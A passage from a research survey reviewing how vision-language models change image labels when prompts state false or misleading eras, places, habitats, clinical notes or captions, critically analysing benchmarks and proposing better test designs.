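The paraphrase test used 160 pairs, 20 from each country, on which the same six models had answered both object questions correctly. In one new wording, the models had to judge whether the scene could realistically have been photographed in that country and period. Five models' scores changed by at most 2.5 points, but CogVLM2-19B's fell from 73.8% to 63.1%.

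The other new wording included the instruction to judge "based only on what is visible". This might have helped if the models had been relying on the text more than the image, but five of the six scored slightly or substantially lower. Llama 3.2 11B dropped from 25.0% to 11.3% and GPT-4o from 85.0% to 80.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 96.3% to 96.9%. The instruction may have been too weak to change how the models used the prompt, or the visible period details may already have been biasing them toward "yes".

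Since Gemini drew the objects, the benchmark might also have favoured Gemini models. Park and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 redraw part of the set, and annotators accepted 432 of the new pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.8% on these and GPT-4o scored 82.3%, so the ranking did not depend on which system drew the object. However, Gemini had still chosen the photographs and objects.

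AnachroBench is good evidence that some models accept a stated period despite a modern object in plain view, but it doesn't measure how often the period changes what they call the object. A model can recognize a drone, call it a drone and still accept that the scene is from 1905, but in the tooth example the name changes from "elephant" to "mammoth".

### Errors of age without a stated era

Models also misjudge age when the prompt names no period. These errors matter for any test of stated era, because models will date some modern objects too early even without a stated era.

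TAB-VLM, the set of questions about Indian artefacts that Ranjan and colleagues published in May 2026, shows these errors in recent models. It covers 1,600 objects from eight periods, from before 3300 BCE to the present, and has six tasks of equal size. GPT-5.2 scored 58.7% overall, but its results varied widely by task. It scored 92.1% at identifying materials that did not exist when an object was made, 65.0% at choosing an object's period from four options, and 37.2% at putting four objects in order of age, where guessing would score about 4%.

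When a picture lacked clear details, the models tended to choose too late a period. This fits cultural anachronism and is the opposite of calling a modern specimen ancient. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that training data with more recent, better documented objects may be responsible. Of the wrong answers to the period question, 68% named a neighbouring period.

Models also often treated the more weathered object as the older one, whatever its actual date. GPT-5.2 judged a well-preserved Bronze Age seal to be more recent than a weathered Classical sculpture, although the seal was more than a thousand years older. A modern bone left outdoors for a few winters could mislead a model in the same way. If a tester submitted a photo of such a bone with the words "found in Ice Age gravel" and the model answered "fossil", the weathering alone might have caused that answer.

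In one small test, the researchers also gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B catalogue text stating each object's type and main material. Accuracy on 120 questions rose from 40.1% to 40.8%, a gain smaller than one question in 120. The text left out periods and dynasties, so the result does not show how a stated era would affect the model. The test also did not include GPT-5.2 or the other eight models.

The weak scores also limit TAB-VLM's usefulness as a test of context. In an analysis of the period question, GPT-4o got none of the Iron Age or Early Medieval objects right, so those periods would add no cases to its flip rate.

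Models dated other museum objects both too early and too late. In *Pothen* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini dated an 1885 American butter pat to the eighteenth century. Claude Haiku 4.5 placed a Chinese basin from 1825–1845 in the reign of the Kangxi emperor (1662–1722), more than a century too early, while Qwen3-VL-Plus placed it in the reign of the Guangxu emperor (1875–1908), decades too late.

A well-known style can also bias a model's dating toward the period people associate with that style. *Seeing Time* (Zhou, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a blue-and-white porcelain pot from the Qing dynasty that a model assigned to the Ming. The model's stated reason was that this kind of porcelain peaked in the early Ming. The prompt offered both dynasties as options without favouring either, so the error came from the model's association of the style with the Ming.

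### Works in an older style

An artist can deliberately work in the style of an earlier century, which makes the picture's style misleading evidence of its age. Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, examined how image encoders handle such works. They collected 6,000 paintings, prints, drawings and sculptures from Wikidata, a public database, with equal numbers from each half-century between 1401 and 2000. Each encoder turned each image into a vector, and a separate statistical model learned to predict the year from the vector. The experiment used no prompt, so it covers only the image side of a VLM.

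With CLIP's encoder, the predicted dates were off by 65.7 years on average, compared with 143.5 years for always predicting a typical date. Encoders trained on images and text together did better than two trained on images alone, whose best average error was 86.2 years. This suggests that text about pictures helps an encoder pick up signs of age.

With SigLIP2, another encoder trained on images and text, the predicted dates were on average 87 years too late for fifteenth-century works and 69 years too early for twentieth-century works. Schneider and Bell attribute this to predictions shifting toward the middle of the date range when the picture is ambiguous, which reduces the average error during training. Any dating model trained this way will date recent works too early. A test of stated era would need to subtract this effect before attributing errors to the stated era.

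Schneider and Bell's main example of an older style is *Design for the Front of a Pulpit*, a drawing by de Coxie with religious subject matter and old-fashioned ornament. Wikidata dates it to 1961, and SigLIP2's prediction was far from that date. Schneider and Bell conclude that the model was dating the style instead of the drawing. However, de Coxie is also the name of a family of Flemish artists who worked centuries earlier, so 1961 may be a mistake in the database. The researchers treat Wikidata's dates as working metadata, not as established fact. If the date is wrong, SigLIP2's estimate from the image could be closer to the true date than Wikidata's, and a VLM that relied on Wikidata would repeat its error.

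The general problem remains despite the doubt about this one drawing. A modern copy of an antique can look entirely old, and a model that labels it old may be interpreting the image correctly. Such objects are poor tests of a stated era's effect because the image alone doesn't determine the correct label. They would instead be useful for testing whether a true statement such as "made in 1961" can correct for a misleading appearance.

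### Colour as a shortcut to age

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported that the presence or absence of colour can outweigh everything else in a photograph when models judge its age. They showed ten models pairs of colour photographs taken between 1952 and 2025 and asked which was earlier. They then removed the colour from either the earlier or the later photograph and asked again. Nothing else changed, so any difference in accuracy came from removing the colour.

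| Share of pairs in which the model picked the earlier photograph (Zhou and colleagues) | Both in colour | Earlier one in grey | Later one in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.8% | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 90.6% | 24.9% |
| Average of ten models | 70.9% | 84.5% | 47.3% |

InternVL3.5-8B picked the grey photograph as the older one in about nine out of ten pairs when that was correct and in three out of four when it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 7.5 points below its colour score when the later photograph was grey. Some shift toward the grey photograph is reasonable, because black-and-white pictures are older on average. The shift becomes an error when the photograph also shows a recent phone or event that settles the date.

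Colour mattered least for subjects with clear signs of age. Zhou and colleagues also told five open models to consider whether their answer would stay the same if the colours were swapped. Even then, the gap between the helpful and the misleading grey photograph averaged 38 points for sports but only 8 for electronics. Product designs change quickly and recognizably, while a football match can look much like one from a few years earlier. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because a weak cue decides the answer only when the rest of the picture is ambiguous.

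The instruction cut the average gap for those five models from 48.5 to 27.5 points, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a gain in robustness. But a smaller gap is not always an improvement. Qwen3-VL-8B relied less on colour but did not become better at dating photographs. Its gap fell from 30 to 16 points because accuracy with the helpful cue dropped from 87% to 72%, while accuracy with the misleading cue hardly changed (57% to 56%).

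All of this concerns a cue in the picture. A prompt that says "this photograph is from 1900" may or may not influence a model that treats grey images as old, and nobody has tested both cues on the same images. Their effects could also add up, for instance when an archive supplies a black-and-white scan with a wrong date.

### Text that implies a year

Zhou and colleagues also tested models with text that implied a year. Each of the 1,500 questions paired a short description of a news event with four photographs from different years. The model had to work out when the event happened and choose the photograph taken that year. None of the photographs showed the event itself.

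Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84.3% correctly and GPT-5.2 49.7%. The eight open models averaged 28.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. One model correctly identified a photograph of the 1966 World Cup but rejected it because it had dated the matching event, Jean-Bédel Bokassa's coup, to 1976 instead of 1966.

The text in this task was true and the model was supposed to use it, so wrong answers don't count as context-induced bias. The task shows that some models can't turn a description of an event into a date they can apply to a picture. If a prompt mentioned a coup without giving a year, such a model would be unlikely to shift its label toward the right decade. It might still react to an explicit "1966", since reacting to a stated year requires no historical knowledge.

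Even an explicit year may have little effect. In a text-only test, *ChronoCulture* (October 2026) compared language models' predictions of survey answers with the answers people in each country gave in different years. On average, naming the intended year brought the predictions little or no closer to that year's answers. The exception was very large cultural changes, where naming the older year helped all six models.

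Surveys differ greatly from photographs of teeth, and a model may associate "Ice Age" with mammoths more easily than "1990" with a pattern of opinion. The result is still a reason to check that a model responds to a stated era at all before treating a flip rate of zero as a sign of good judgement.

### What each design can measure

The studies differ in whether the prompt states an era and in what they compare, which determines how much they can reveal about stated era:

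| Design | Era in the prompt | Comparison | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnachroBench (Park and colleagues) | Stated, and true of the original photograph | Modern object against period-appropriate object | How often a model accepts a stated setting despite an object that rules it out |
| TAB-VLM (Ranjan and colleagues) | None | Six tasks, with one small test of catalogue text | Errors about age that occur before anyone states an era |
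| Colour test (Zhou and colleagues) | None | Same photographs with and without colour | How far a visible cue moves a judgement of age |
| News test (Zhou and colleagues) | Implied by an event | Four photographs from different years | Whether a model can connect dated text to a picture |
| Art dating (Schneider and Bell) | No prompt | Predicted year against catalogue date | Errors about age in the image encoder alone |

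None of these experiments compares answers to the same question about the same picture with and without a false era stated. The colour test has the closest design, because it changes only the colour of the photographs. Changing the wording instead of the colour would measure the effect of stating an era.

In another task by Zhou and colleagues, models estimated the year of 1,028 dated photographs from a neutral prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the exact year for 55.6% of them and GPT-5.2 for 41.0%, with average errors of 1.9 and 3.6 years. The same photographs could be used to measure a flip rate directly, by adding a false year to the prompt for those a model had dated correctly.

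AnachroBench would also need a neutral question about the date and a version of the setting question in which "yes" means that something is out of place. The second would expose a model's habit of answering "yes". For modern bones and shells, the harder task is choosing the specimens, because a specialist must be able to tell from the photograph alone that each one is modern.

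## Experiments that state a place or habitat

Research on stated places comes closer to testing the bias directly than research on stated eras does, because one food benchmark has neutral, true and misleading versions of the same task.

### Dishes and misleading places

*WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024) had 18 VLMs name dishes from photographs. Neutral prompts asked only for the dish's name. Other prompts also gave its true origin, as in "What is the common name for this dish in Brazil?" Misleading prompts mentioned a place or cuisine that didn't belong to the dish. For example, the prompt for a photograph of eggs Benedict mentioned that the user had eaten lunch at a Korean restaurant the day before.

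| Correct dish chosen from five options (Winata and colleagues) | No place | True place | Misleading place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 91.6% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.1% | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 77.7% | 82.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 74.2% | 80.8% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.8% | 81.7% | 57.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 34.6% | 43.5% | 34.8% |

Stating the true place raised the five stronger models' accuracy, and stating a misleading one lowered it by roughly twice as much. LLaVA's accuracy did not fall, but it was already close to the 20% expected from guessing.

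A Korean lunch yesterday is almost no evidence about today's dish, so prompts like that one should barely change a model's answer. Reasonable trust in the user therefore can't explain the losses. GPT-4o's drop means that it misnamed at least 7% of the dishes it would otherwise have named correctly. For GPT-4o mini, the figure is 21%. Both figures have to assume that the dishes in the two conditions were equally hard, because Winata and colleagues appear to have sampled them separately.

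These percentages count every wrong answer, so they are still not flip rates. The wrong options were dishes with similar names and descriptions, so the list for eggs Benedict may not have included anything Korean. Winata and colleagues report that models often based their answers on the misleading place, but they don't give a count. When GPT-4o had to write the dish's name without options, its accuracy fell by about a third, from 21.9% to 14.8%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

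### "I took this photo near …"

When people tell a model where they are, they usually say something true but imprecise. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this kind of context with 159 street-level photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities. In the neutral prompt, they asked where the photo was taken. The other prompts began with "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place between 0.5 and 6 km from the site.

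They varied X in steps while keeping the photograph the same. Each site had up to 18 reference places, spread over three distance bands and three levels of everyday use. A text-only language model rated everyday use from 0 to 5, based on how often people would name the place to say where they are. This differs from fame, since a curiosity museum can attract many readers online even if nobody uses it to describe their location.

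Zhang and Wang tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each model had to name a city, an area and a building, and was not allowed to answer "unknown". Zhang and Wang looked up the coordinates of the named place, measured its distance from the true site, and counted how often the answer repeated X.

The models repeated X in 24.6% of answers overall, and the rate hardly depended on which place it was. It was 24.4% for places that everyone uses to give directions and 22.9% for places that almost nobody uses. Distance made little difference either:

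| Distance from the site to the hint | 0.5–1.5 km | 1.5–3 km | 3–6 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeat the hint | 27.4% | 22.1% | 24.6% |
| Median of error ÷ hint distance, 65 hard sites | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Median of error ÷ hint distance, 44 easy sites | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

A site counts as easy if, without a hint, at least half of the models' answers were within 1 km and more specific than the city. At hard sites, the typical answer was as far from the truth as the hint was. Zhang and Wang conclude that the answer at these sites is the hint. That goes too far, because only 29.6% of answers at hard sites named the reference place. Many of the others may have named somewhere close to it, but an answer can also be as far from the truth as the hint in a different direction.

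A regression measures how quickly the error grows as the hint moves away:

$$\log_{10}(\text{error}) = a + \beta\, d$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the hint in kilometres. On this set of places, $\beta$ would be 0 if the hint had no effect and 0.176 if a model always repeated it. The estimate for all five models together was 0.082, a little under half the latter value. Moving the hint from 0.5 to 6 km away therefore multiplied the error by $10^{0.082 \times 5.5}$, or about 2.8. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest slope (0.050) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest (0.105).

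### How much of this reliance is a mistake?

Following the hint is sensible when little in the photograph identifies the place. The answer format also encouraged models to repeat the hint. When models were allowed to answer "unknown", they declined to name a building in 43.6% of responses, compared with 1.6% when they had to guess.

The prompt does not state how far away the hinted place is, so a model can discount a distant hint only by checking it against the picture. At easy sites the models did this to some extent, but the typical error still rose from 0.54 km with the nearest hints to 0.99 km with the farthest. The farthest hints also come close to misleading context, because few people in central Paris would say they were "near" something 6 km away.

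Zhang and Wang treat the flat response to everyday use as a clearer failure, because a model can judge from a place's name whether people navigate by that place. But an obscure reference place is not obviously worse evidence than a famous one. Someone who mentions a little-known chapel may well be standing beside it, whereas "near the Eiffel Tower" can cover a large part of a city.

At easy sites, a true hint naming a nearby place made only Gemini 3.6 Flash less accurate, by 8.4 points, once the baseline was corrected. Three models had seemed to do worse in the first comparison, partly because some sites had counted as easy only through lucky answers without a hint, which inflated the baseline. Zhang and Wang corrected for this by using half of the no-hint answers to classify the sites and the other half as the baseline. After the correction, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 20.2 points, though some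 gains were automatic, since repeating a place less than 1 km away counted as a correct answer.

### Confirming a false location

In a second task, the models judged a claim instead of naming a place. The prompt stated that the photo was taken within 150 metres of a named place, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" with a confidence between 0 and 1. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms use a tolerance of about this size to decide whether a driver has arrived. False claims named places from 150 m to 6 km away. The test used 100 photographs from 90 sites and produced 6,270 answers.

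The table compares the two tasks. Zhang and Wang published $d'$ and a measure of lean for each distance band, and the acceptance rates in the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Repeats the hint (first task) | Accepts a true claim | Accepts a false claim, 150–300 m away | Accepts a false claim, 3–6 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.2% | 93.5% | about 79% | about 19% |
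| Claude Opus 5 | 19.2% | 47.2% | about 35% | about 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 78.7% | about 72% | about 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.6% | 70.4% | about 61% | about 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.3% | 44.4% | about 26% | about 10% |

No model could reliably tell the right place from one a street or two away; the best $d'$ was 0.68, for Gemini. These errors are weak evidence of susceptibility to text, because two streets in the same neighbourhood can look alike and the picture may not show which is correct. Accepting a claim that is 3–6 km off is stronger evidence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about half the time.

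Two controls tested whether the models used the photograph. With a plain grey image, every model rejected every claim. With a street photograph from another continent, four models each accepted at most 3.5% of claims, but Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 18.1%. This is the study's clearest case of a model following the text over a picture that contradicts it, but the prompt named the place without its city, so the name may not have been enough for Haiku to identify the continent.

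The models reported a confidence of at least 0.8 for 83.8% of their false acceptances. The share was 9.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so a platform could use low confidence to filter out errors from the first model but not the second.

The model rankings don't support Zhang and Wang's description of repeating a hint and confirming a false claim as two forms of the same failure. Qwen3-VL-8B repeated hints most often but accepted few false claims, while Gemini repeated them least often but accepted many false claims about nearby places. Five models are too few to rule out a link, but a model that rarely makes one of these errors may still often make the other.

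### Coordinates instead of words

Cameras often record their location as coordinates, which software can pass to a model as text. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps six decision models, which give a probability for each label on a supplied list instead of writing an answer. Four were open (pplx-decider-v1.2, GLiDE-27B, KnowLine-31B-Gen1 and Sieve-31B-v3) and two were closed (GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14).

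The researchers tested each item with the image alone, the coordinates alone, and both together. The images were everyday photographs, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. The wildlife collections cover thousands of species, so they gave the models a shortlist of 20 for each photograph. An ordinary image classifier chose the shortlist, which contained the right species 92% of the time.

| Open models (Wongso and colleagues) | Expected from guessing | Coordinates alone, best model | Gain from adding coordinates to the image |
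|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, 100 labels | 1.0% | 6.8% | Almost none |
| Satellite pictures, 62 labels | 1.6% | 4.4% | Almost none |
| Species, shortlists of 20 | 4.6% | 19.0% | 5.4 to 7.0 points |

Coordinates helped the models identify species, because some species are more likely than others in a given place. They were little help in working out what an everyday photograph showed. On those photographs, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14 scored about half a point lower with coordinates than without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 2,000.

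The models also used less of the location information than they could have. When the researchers left the coordinates out of the prompt and instead multiplied each model's probabilities by a separate estimate of how likely each species was at that location, the open models gained 13 to 14 points on one wildlife collection and 25 to 27 on the other. The estimate came from a system trained on records from the same collections, so it may have had better information than the models about where the species occur. Even allowing for that advantage, a gap this large suggests that the models shifted too little toward true context, which is the opposite of context-induced bias.

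The coordinates were always true, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when image and place disagree. Giving each photograph the coordinates of another one would test that. A small effect would not show that the models resist misleading places in general, because they infer little about a place from its coordinates. In a separate task without images, the models ranked 2,000 locations by properties such as population density. Most of their rankings matched the true ones only loosely when the locations were given as coordinates (correlations of up to 0.40), but the correlations were between 0.69 and 0.87 with place names. A false "photographed in Kenya" could therefore affect a label more than a false latitude and longitude.

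A place name can also trigger associations unrelated to evidence. Wongso and colleagues asked the models to rate the intelligence, morality and other traits of each location's residents, again without images, so the ratings came entirely from the language prior. All six models gave lower ratings to residents of places with worse living conditions. On a subset of 500 locations, the correlation between Jev-1.14's intelligence ratings and infant mortality was −0.75 when the prompt used coordinates and −0.90 when it used place names.

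### A habitat stated in words

Few tests state a habitat in words and measure the resulting species labels. The closest, *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* (Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen, December 2023), used CLIP and added each species' usual habitat to its label. For example, the label for Scott's oriole mentioned desert, and the label for the evening grosbeak mentioned pine and oak woods. On two standard collections of bird photographs, this raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, depending on the other descriptions in the label.

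This gain is weak evidence of how a model would treat a user's statement, because the experiment added each species' habitat to its label whatever the photograph showed. The word "desert" can raise the score of the oriole's label when CLIP matches it to sand and cactus in the image. The experiment also had no control with irrelevant text of similar length. Random characters raised accuracy in the PerceptionCLIP tests, so some of the gain may be unrelated to habitat.

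No published test seems to have named a false habitat, such as a reef, desert or wetland, in the prompt and counted how many species labels changed. The direction and size of that effect are unknown for current models.

Such a test would need clear photographs. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested four small VLMs and a specialist model on 96 species, using ordinary wildlife photographs and camera-trap images. Accuracy was 9.6 to 26.6 points lower on the camera-trap images, so a habitat test on them would have fewer correct labels that the stated habitat could change. When the models could write any name, 5.9% to 9.6% of their answers were names of species that do not exist. A tester would need to count these separately from errors that fit the stated habitat.

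### A habitat visible in the picture

Far more evidence exists on backgrounds that are visible in the image. Nguyen and colleagues painted birds out of photographs and tested ordinary image classifiers, trained on 200 species, on what was left. The classifiers still named the right species 5.5% to 6.0% of the time, more than ten times the rate from guessing. The background therefore carries information about the bird, and using it can help a model trained on photographs identify the species.

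In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly generative VLMs depend on such cues. For each target object, they used GPT-4 to suggest things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and an object detector to sort photographs by how clearly each showed the cue. They then asked each VLM whether the target was present and compared its answers for photographs with the strongest and weakest signs of the cue.

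On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o mini recognized the target object when it was present 67.6% of the time without the cue and 88.0% with it. When the target was absent, the cue raised false detections from 1.4% to 11.2%. Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, was more accurate but showed the same pattern. The cue raised its recognition from 86.4% to 96.9% and its false detections from 0.3% to 6.8%.

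These figures describe the worst cue for each object, since the researchers tried many cues and kept the one with the largest gap. The photographs also differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant away from a road may be smaller or partly hidden. In a test on three models, telling them to avoid misleading background cues increased false detections when the cue was visible, from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA 1.6.

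Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *COOCO*, controlled the scene more closely by keeping the background and replacing the object. They used image-editing software to insert objects that were closely, moderately or barely related to each scene. In one office photograph, for example, they replaced a laptop with a large ham. Six open VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then named the object in a marked area.

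The models named about 80% of the original objects correctly, but only about 40% of the replacements that did not suit the scene. They named about 50% of the replacements that did suit it, so the unsuitable setting could explain only about 10 points of the 40-point drop. Accuracy stayed at about 80% when the new object was of the same kind as the original, so the editing itself did not cause the rest of the drop. The replacements may have been less familiar objects.

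The results were clearer when Merlo and colleagues added moderate visual noise to the object. Accuracy fell to about 50% for the original objects and almost to zero for the replacements. The models could still guess a laptop from the office around it, but that guess was wrong when a ham had replaced the laptop. When the noise was added to the background instead, the answers matched the images slightly better for objects that didn't suit the scene, as expected if the background had been misleading the models.

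### Why words and background need separate controls

In field photographs, the stated habitat usually matches the visible one. If a model mislabels a bird photographed in a forest when the prompt includes "photographed in a forest", either the trees or the sentence could have caused the error. Stating a false habitat doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the background then conflicts with the sentence and may reduce its influence.

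The two birds from the CLIP experiment can illustrate a better design. Both are black and yellow, but a specialist can tell them apart by the bill, which is slender in Scott's oriole and very thick in the evening grosbeak. Suppose that a tester has a clear photograph of the oriole and can change its background:

| Oriole's background | Neutral prompt | "Photographed in a pine forest" |
|---|---|---|
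| Desert | Normal accuracy | False words, with a background that contradicts them |
| Plain grey | Accuracy from the bird alone | Effect of the words alone |
| Pine forest | Effect of the background alone | Words and background both favour the grosbeak |

Comparing the two prompts within a row measures the effect of the words, and comparing rows under the neutral prompt measures the effect of the background. The two effects may not be additive. A model might answer "evening grosbeak" in the plain grey row but "Scott's oriole" in the desert row, because the visible desert outweighs the place stated in the prompt. A test on unedited photographs would then give a low flip rate that doesn't apply to close-ups, museum specimens or birds against the sky.

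Editing the background can itself cause errors, so the tester should also paste the oriole onto a different desert. If accuracy falls there too, the cause is the editing rather than the habitat.

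## Experiments with false or irrelevant text beside the image

Several studies from 2026 directly measured how text affects a model's answers about an image by keeping the image fixed and changing only the text. They used medical notes, false captions, persuasive messages and irrelevant sentences. The studies are not mainly about eras or habitats, and the models they tested are older than the strongest models of December 2026. But they help explain why text changes a model's answer, which can happen because the text names a wrong answer, argues for one, or is simply present.

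### Misleading notes and misleading pictures

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) compared misleading text with misleading images on the same chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed 240 cases, confirmed one main finding in each, and chose a second finding that was plausible but absent from the report. The researchers then added text or visual material to the X-rays. The text was the reason for the scan, the report on an earlier scan, or a preliminary note on the current one. The visual material was an earlier X-ray or an arrow drawn on the current one. Each kind of addition had a reliable and a misleading version, which made 2,522 test items in all.

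The radiologist wrote the misleading text by replacing the true finding with the false one and keeping details such as side and severity. In an invented example, the X-ray shows a collapsed left lung and the note describes fluid around the left lung. The misleading earlier X-ray came from a different patient who had the false finding, and the misleading arrow pointed away from the true finding. Models had to pick one of twelve labels and reply with a single letter.

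The ten models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, five general open models and two specialist medical ones. The researchers queried the first three in May 2026. The table counts only X-rays that a model had labelled correctly from the image alone.

| Added material (average of ten models) | Correct label lost, reliable version | Correct label lost, misleading version | Share of misleading-version errors that match the false finding |
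|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

When models erred after misleading text, they usually gave the false finding it named. Their errors after misleading images were mostly spread across other wrong labels. Over all models, 713 of the 956 errors after misleading text matched the false finding (74.6%), compared with 78 of the 443 errors after misleading images (17.6%). A wrong label picked at random would match about 9% of the time.

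The flip rate defined for the tooth can be calculated from these counts. Together, the ten models labelled 570 X-rays correctly from the image alone. With the misleading preliminary note, 368 of those answers changed to the false finding, a flip rate of 65%. For the other two kinds of text, the combined flip rate was 30%.

However, the comparison between text and images may be unfair. A note states the false finding, but a model has to recognize it in another patient's X-ray, and nobody checked whether the models could. They were poor at reading X-rays, with image-only accuracy between 8.3% and 35.8%. The results may therefore mean that these models understand notes better than X-rays, not that they trust text more than images when they understand both.

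The reliable versions show how often a correct answer changes even when nobody is trying to mislead the model. Some of these changes are understandable, since an earlier report can truthfully describe a condition that has since cleared. The model lost only 14 points more with the misleading version than with the reliable one when the text was the reason for the scan, but 65 points more when it was the preliminary note.

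### Was it wrong to follow the note?

A reader who is bad at X-rays should usually believe a colleague's note. The models averaged 23.8% accuracy from the image alone, 66.2% with a correct preliminary note and 9.3% with a misleading one. If a share $p$ of notes is correct, average accuracy with notes is

$$66.2\,p + 9.3\,(1 - p)$$

This exceeds 23.8% once $p$ is above about 0.25, so the models would do better with notes than without them unless roughly three-quarters or more of the notes were wrong. Much of their deference to the notes was reasonable by the standard of a justified shift, given how little they could get from the picture.

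That doesn't make the behaviour safe in a clinic, where a second opinion would be valuable precisely when the note is false. But a high flip rate on images that a model can barely read is weak evidence of how it would treat a clear photograph of an elephant molar.

The set also has weaknesses. One radiologist wrote or checked all the material. A second radiologist reviewed the misleading text for 51 cases and confirmed the main finding in 43, had doubts about six, and objected to two. Models could not decline to answer, and the closed models ran with minimal reasoning. The wording of the instructions also affected the results, since GPT-5.5 followed false notes less often when told to prefer the image if the two conflicted.

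### Had the model read the picture correctly first?

Counting only answers that were correct without the text is meant to exclude images a model could not interpret, but it works poorly when correct answers are partly luck. Llama 3.2 11B labelled 20 of the 240 X-rays correctly, the number expected from guessing among twelve labels. A lucky guess is likely to change with any change to the prompt. To check whether this affected their results, Lee and colleagues dropped the models with image-only accuracy below 20%, and the gap between text and images in matching errors stayed at about 56 points.

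Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, did not restrict the count, which makes their most striking result harder to interpret. They study "contextual sycophancy", in which outside text overrides what the image shows. Half of their 998 cases use AI-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense, and the other half use ordinary ImageNet photographs. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and three sentences, one true, one false and one irrelevant.

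For the odd pictures, the false sentence supports the answer that common sense suggests. A hypothetical item would show a child beside a snowman on a sunny beach and ask what the child has built. The false sentence would be "The child has built a sandcastle."

The researchers tested six models in April and May 2026. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, giving half credit for refusals and uncertain replies.

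| Odd pictures (Lai and Huang) | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy, true sentence | Accuracy, false sentence | Answers that adopt the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 17.8% | 7.9% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 44.1% | 66.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 29.3% | 52.3% | 54.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 38.3% | 49.3% | 23.0% |
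| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2% | 60.1% | 77.8% | 14.2% |

GPT-5.1 adopted the false claim in 92% of its answers, but the false sentence did not cause all of those errors. The model scored only 26.3% before it saw any text, so it had probably already given the common-sense answer to many questions. The false sentence supports that same answer, so the 92% combines the sentence's effect with the model's language prior. The drop from 26.3% to 7.9% is a better guide to the sentence's effect. GPT-5.1 lost at least 70% of the credit it had earned from the image alone.

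The other five models did better with a false sentence than with either a true one or no text. One possible explanation is that the questions invited ordinary answers, and a sentence that clashed with the picture drew attention to what was odd about it, without improving the models' view of it. For example, the word "sandcastle" may have led a model to re-examine the snowman in the picture.

Other features of the experiment may have contributed. The prompt with text also told the models to prioritize the picture, while the image-only prompt did not. Nobody had manually checked the sentences labeled true, and the grading model had access to the type of sentence given before each answer. The grades seem sound, since human auditors disagreed with only one of the 719 they checked. But the image-only condition is not a neutral baseline, so a flip rate calculated from it would be unreliable.

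The ordinary photographs are a clearer test, because their false sentences contradict both the picture and common sense. GPT-5.1 scored 64.0% on these photographs without text and 39.1% with the false sentence. It lost at least 39% of the credit it had earned without text, and the language prior can't explain that loss.

### Plain assertion and persuasion

Lai and Huang also wrote weaker versions of the false claims that were vaguer and more hedged. On ordinary photographs, GPT-5.1 scored 64.1% with the weakest version and 62.5% with the middle one, almost the same as with no text. Only the original, detailed claim caused a large drop. On the odd pictures, the weaker versions raised accuracy from 26.3% to 39.1% and 48.3%. The versions differed in detail, in confidence and in whether they described the image directly, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

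The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the false sentences. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% on the full set with Gemini's false sentences, but 68.0% on 100 of the odd pictures when GPT-4o rewrote them. The smaller set may have been somewhat easier, but that is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap. A test that uses one model's sentences may therefore measure susceptibility to that model's style as much as to false text in general.

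The third study of false claims, *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), examined persuasion. It introduced CONTEXT-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with messages that argue for a wrong answer. The researchers began with 2,000 questions about everyday photographs and kept the 920 that all eleven of their models answered correctly. This filter guards against lucky guesses much better than the one for the X-rays, because eleven models would rarely all guess right on the same question.

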